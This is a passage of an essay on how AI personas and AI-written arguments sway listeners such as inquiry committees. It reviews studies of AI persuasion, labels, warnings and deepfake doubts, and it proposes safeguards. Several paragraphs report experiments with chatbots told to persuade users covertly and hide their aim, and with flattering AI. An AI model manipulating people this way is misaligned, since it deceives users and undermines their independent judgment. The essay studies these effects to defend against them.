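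There is also little evidence that people defer to AI because it is AI. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports experiments in which mock jurors received conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI system. The reanalysis in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* found that mitigating circumstances changed the sentences jurors chose, but the source of the advice had no significant effect. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. A persona's story, face and fluency are probably a greater danger than any authority people give to machines.

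### What studies of persuasion add

In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated a British policy proposal before and after a typed conversation with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale, they shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

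The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54, and the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. This is worrying for testimony from a persona, which can keep producing details under questioning, such as bedrooms and creaking stairs.

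Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, got a very different result when nobody had agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against its user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

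When arguing covertly, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Even those who did changed their views little, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. The covert result is therefore a fair guide to what happens when a committee member uses a slanted chatbot for everyday tasks. A hearing is closer to the open conversation, because the members have to listen.

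### From one listener to a committee

The participants in these persuasion studies were members of the public who answered privately and didn't have to give reasons. A committee has staff, opposing evidence and a duty to give reasons, and its members can correct one another. All of these should help, although the experiments don't measure how much.

Delay probably helps too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A committee that votes the same afternoon doesn't get this benefit. An inquiry may take a year, but its transcript preserves the persona's words, and a drafter who rereads them can treat a lead as a finding.

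Deliberation can make an error smaller or larger. Suppose five members vote, and each independently has a 40% chance of giving the persona too much credit. A majority will then do so 32% of the time. If each member's chance is 60%, the majority's rises to 68%. Real members also influence one another, and they share errors because they watched the same performance. In a 1996 review comparing individuals and groups, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer concluded that groups are sometimes less biased than their members and sometimes more.

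### Labels, warnings and instructions to disregard

A label that only identifies the author as AI does little to make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for a policy. The messages moved their views by about 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as written by an expert AI model, those labeled as written by a human expert, and those with no label.

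Disclosing a chatbot's purpose reduces its influence more than labelling it as an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. It shifted their views by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When they could also read its instructions, including the position it would argue and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3. The label alone added almost no information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

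A general warning may be enough to make listeners less easily persuaded by a model. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that developers or users can prompt a model to persuade and that it may present facts selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference.

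These studies tested arguments, and an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, so people weren't necessarily wrong to ignore a plain AI label. A statement like "I heard no siren" contains no argument, so believing it depends on trusting the speaker, and knowing that the speaker is artificial ought to matter much more. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound personal and human.

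Halving an effect is also a crude correction. Suppose the panel and the persona's statement about the siren would each move an unwarned chairman from 50% to 70%. A warning that halved each shift would leave him at 60% on both claims, which is about right for the panel but ten points too high for the siren.

Courts have long relied on telling jurors to disregard evidence. Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined the results of 48 studies in 2006 and found that such instructions did not reliably remove the evidence's effect. They also found that jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason. In experiments with more than 200 American judges, published in 2005, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski found that many judges also could not ignore inadmissible information such as a privileged conversation, although they did ignore an unlawfully obtained confession. Calling a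 persona's statement "AI-generated" does not give the chairman a reason to ignore it, so if counsel has tested the persona, she should explain that it gives the same answer whether or not its file records a siren.

### When people dismiss accurate output

People can also give a machine too little credit. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. The research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI rather than human.

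A label can change people's opinion of a text without changing how much the text influences them, which may explain the apparent conflict between this and Gallegos and colleagues' result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, explicit labels made a flattering AI seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed it. A committee could make both mistakes at once. It might leave a well-tested panel out of its reasons because a machine produced the figures, yet be influenced by a persona's story without noticing. If the charity had corrected its panel against 200 interviews, ignoring the panel could widen the margin of error from 5 points to 7.

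Warnings about deepfakes can also lead people to give less weight to real evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a genuine video of an actor giving the confession. Wrongly flagging it as a deepfake lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the rating to 1.49, though the reminder did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Opening an inquiry with such a reminder could lead people to give less weight to a resident's genuine phone footage, so an inquiry should confine its warnings to the item concerned.

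A party may also exploit this suspicion by calling genuine footage fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that researchers had not yet seen this tactic in proceedings over mass atrocities but thought it might become popular.

### Possible safeguards

An inquiry can change how it receives the testimony instead of relying on listeners to correct for it.

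| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text instead of a voice and face | Tested only on other material: video has a small advantage over text in political messages |
| Totals instead of individual characters | Tested only on charity appeals |
| Human witnesses first | Not tested in any of these experiments |
| Short, slow answers | Tested on policy arguments: AI lost its advantage over coached debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
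| Disclosure of the aim and instructions | Tested on policy arguments: the effect halved (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) |
| Warning that a particular witness is fake | Tested on a deepfake accusation: the effect fell but remained (Spearing and colleagues) |

Presenting a persona's testimony as text removes the face of a dead woman, which may matter a great deal to people who knew her. But Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was more persuasive than the debaters even in text alone, so a written persona can still persuade, and limiting the length of its answers may help more than removing the face.

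Reporting totals across personas removes the individual story that holds listeners' attention. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about one hungry girl donated about twice as much as people who read statistics about hunger. The study measured donations, though, not whether people believed what they read. Totals can also mislead, because a figure such as "62% of simulated residents" looks like a survey result.

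The case for hearing residents first rests on Spearing and colleagues' explanation of why warnings fell short. People who discard the only account of an event are left with a gap, and may go back to that account to fill it. If the residents and the maintenance log have already explained what happened to the siren, listeners have less reason to fall back on the persona's sentence. But a persona heard last can't suggest questions for witnesses who have already gone home, unless counsel has collected its leads beforehand.
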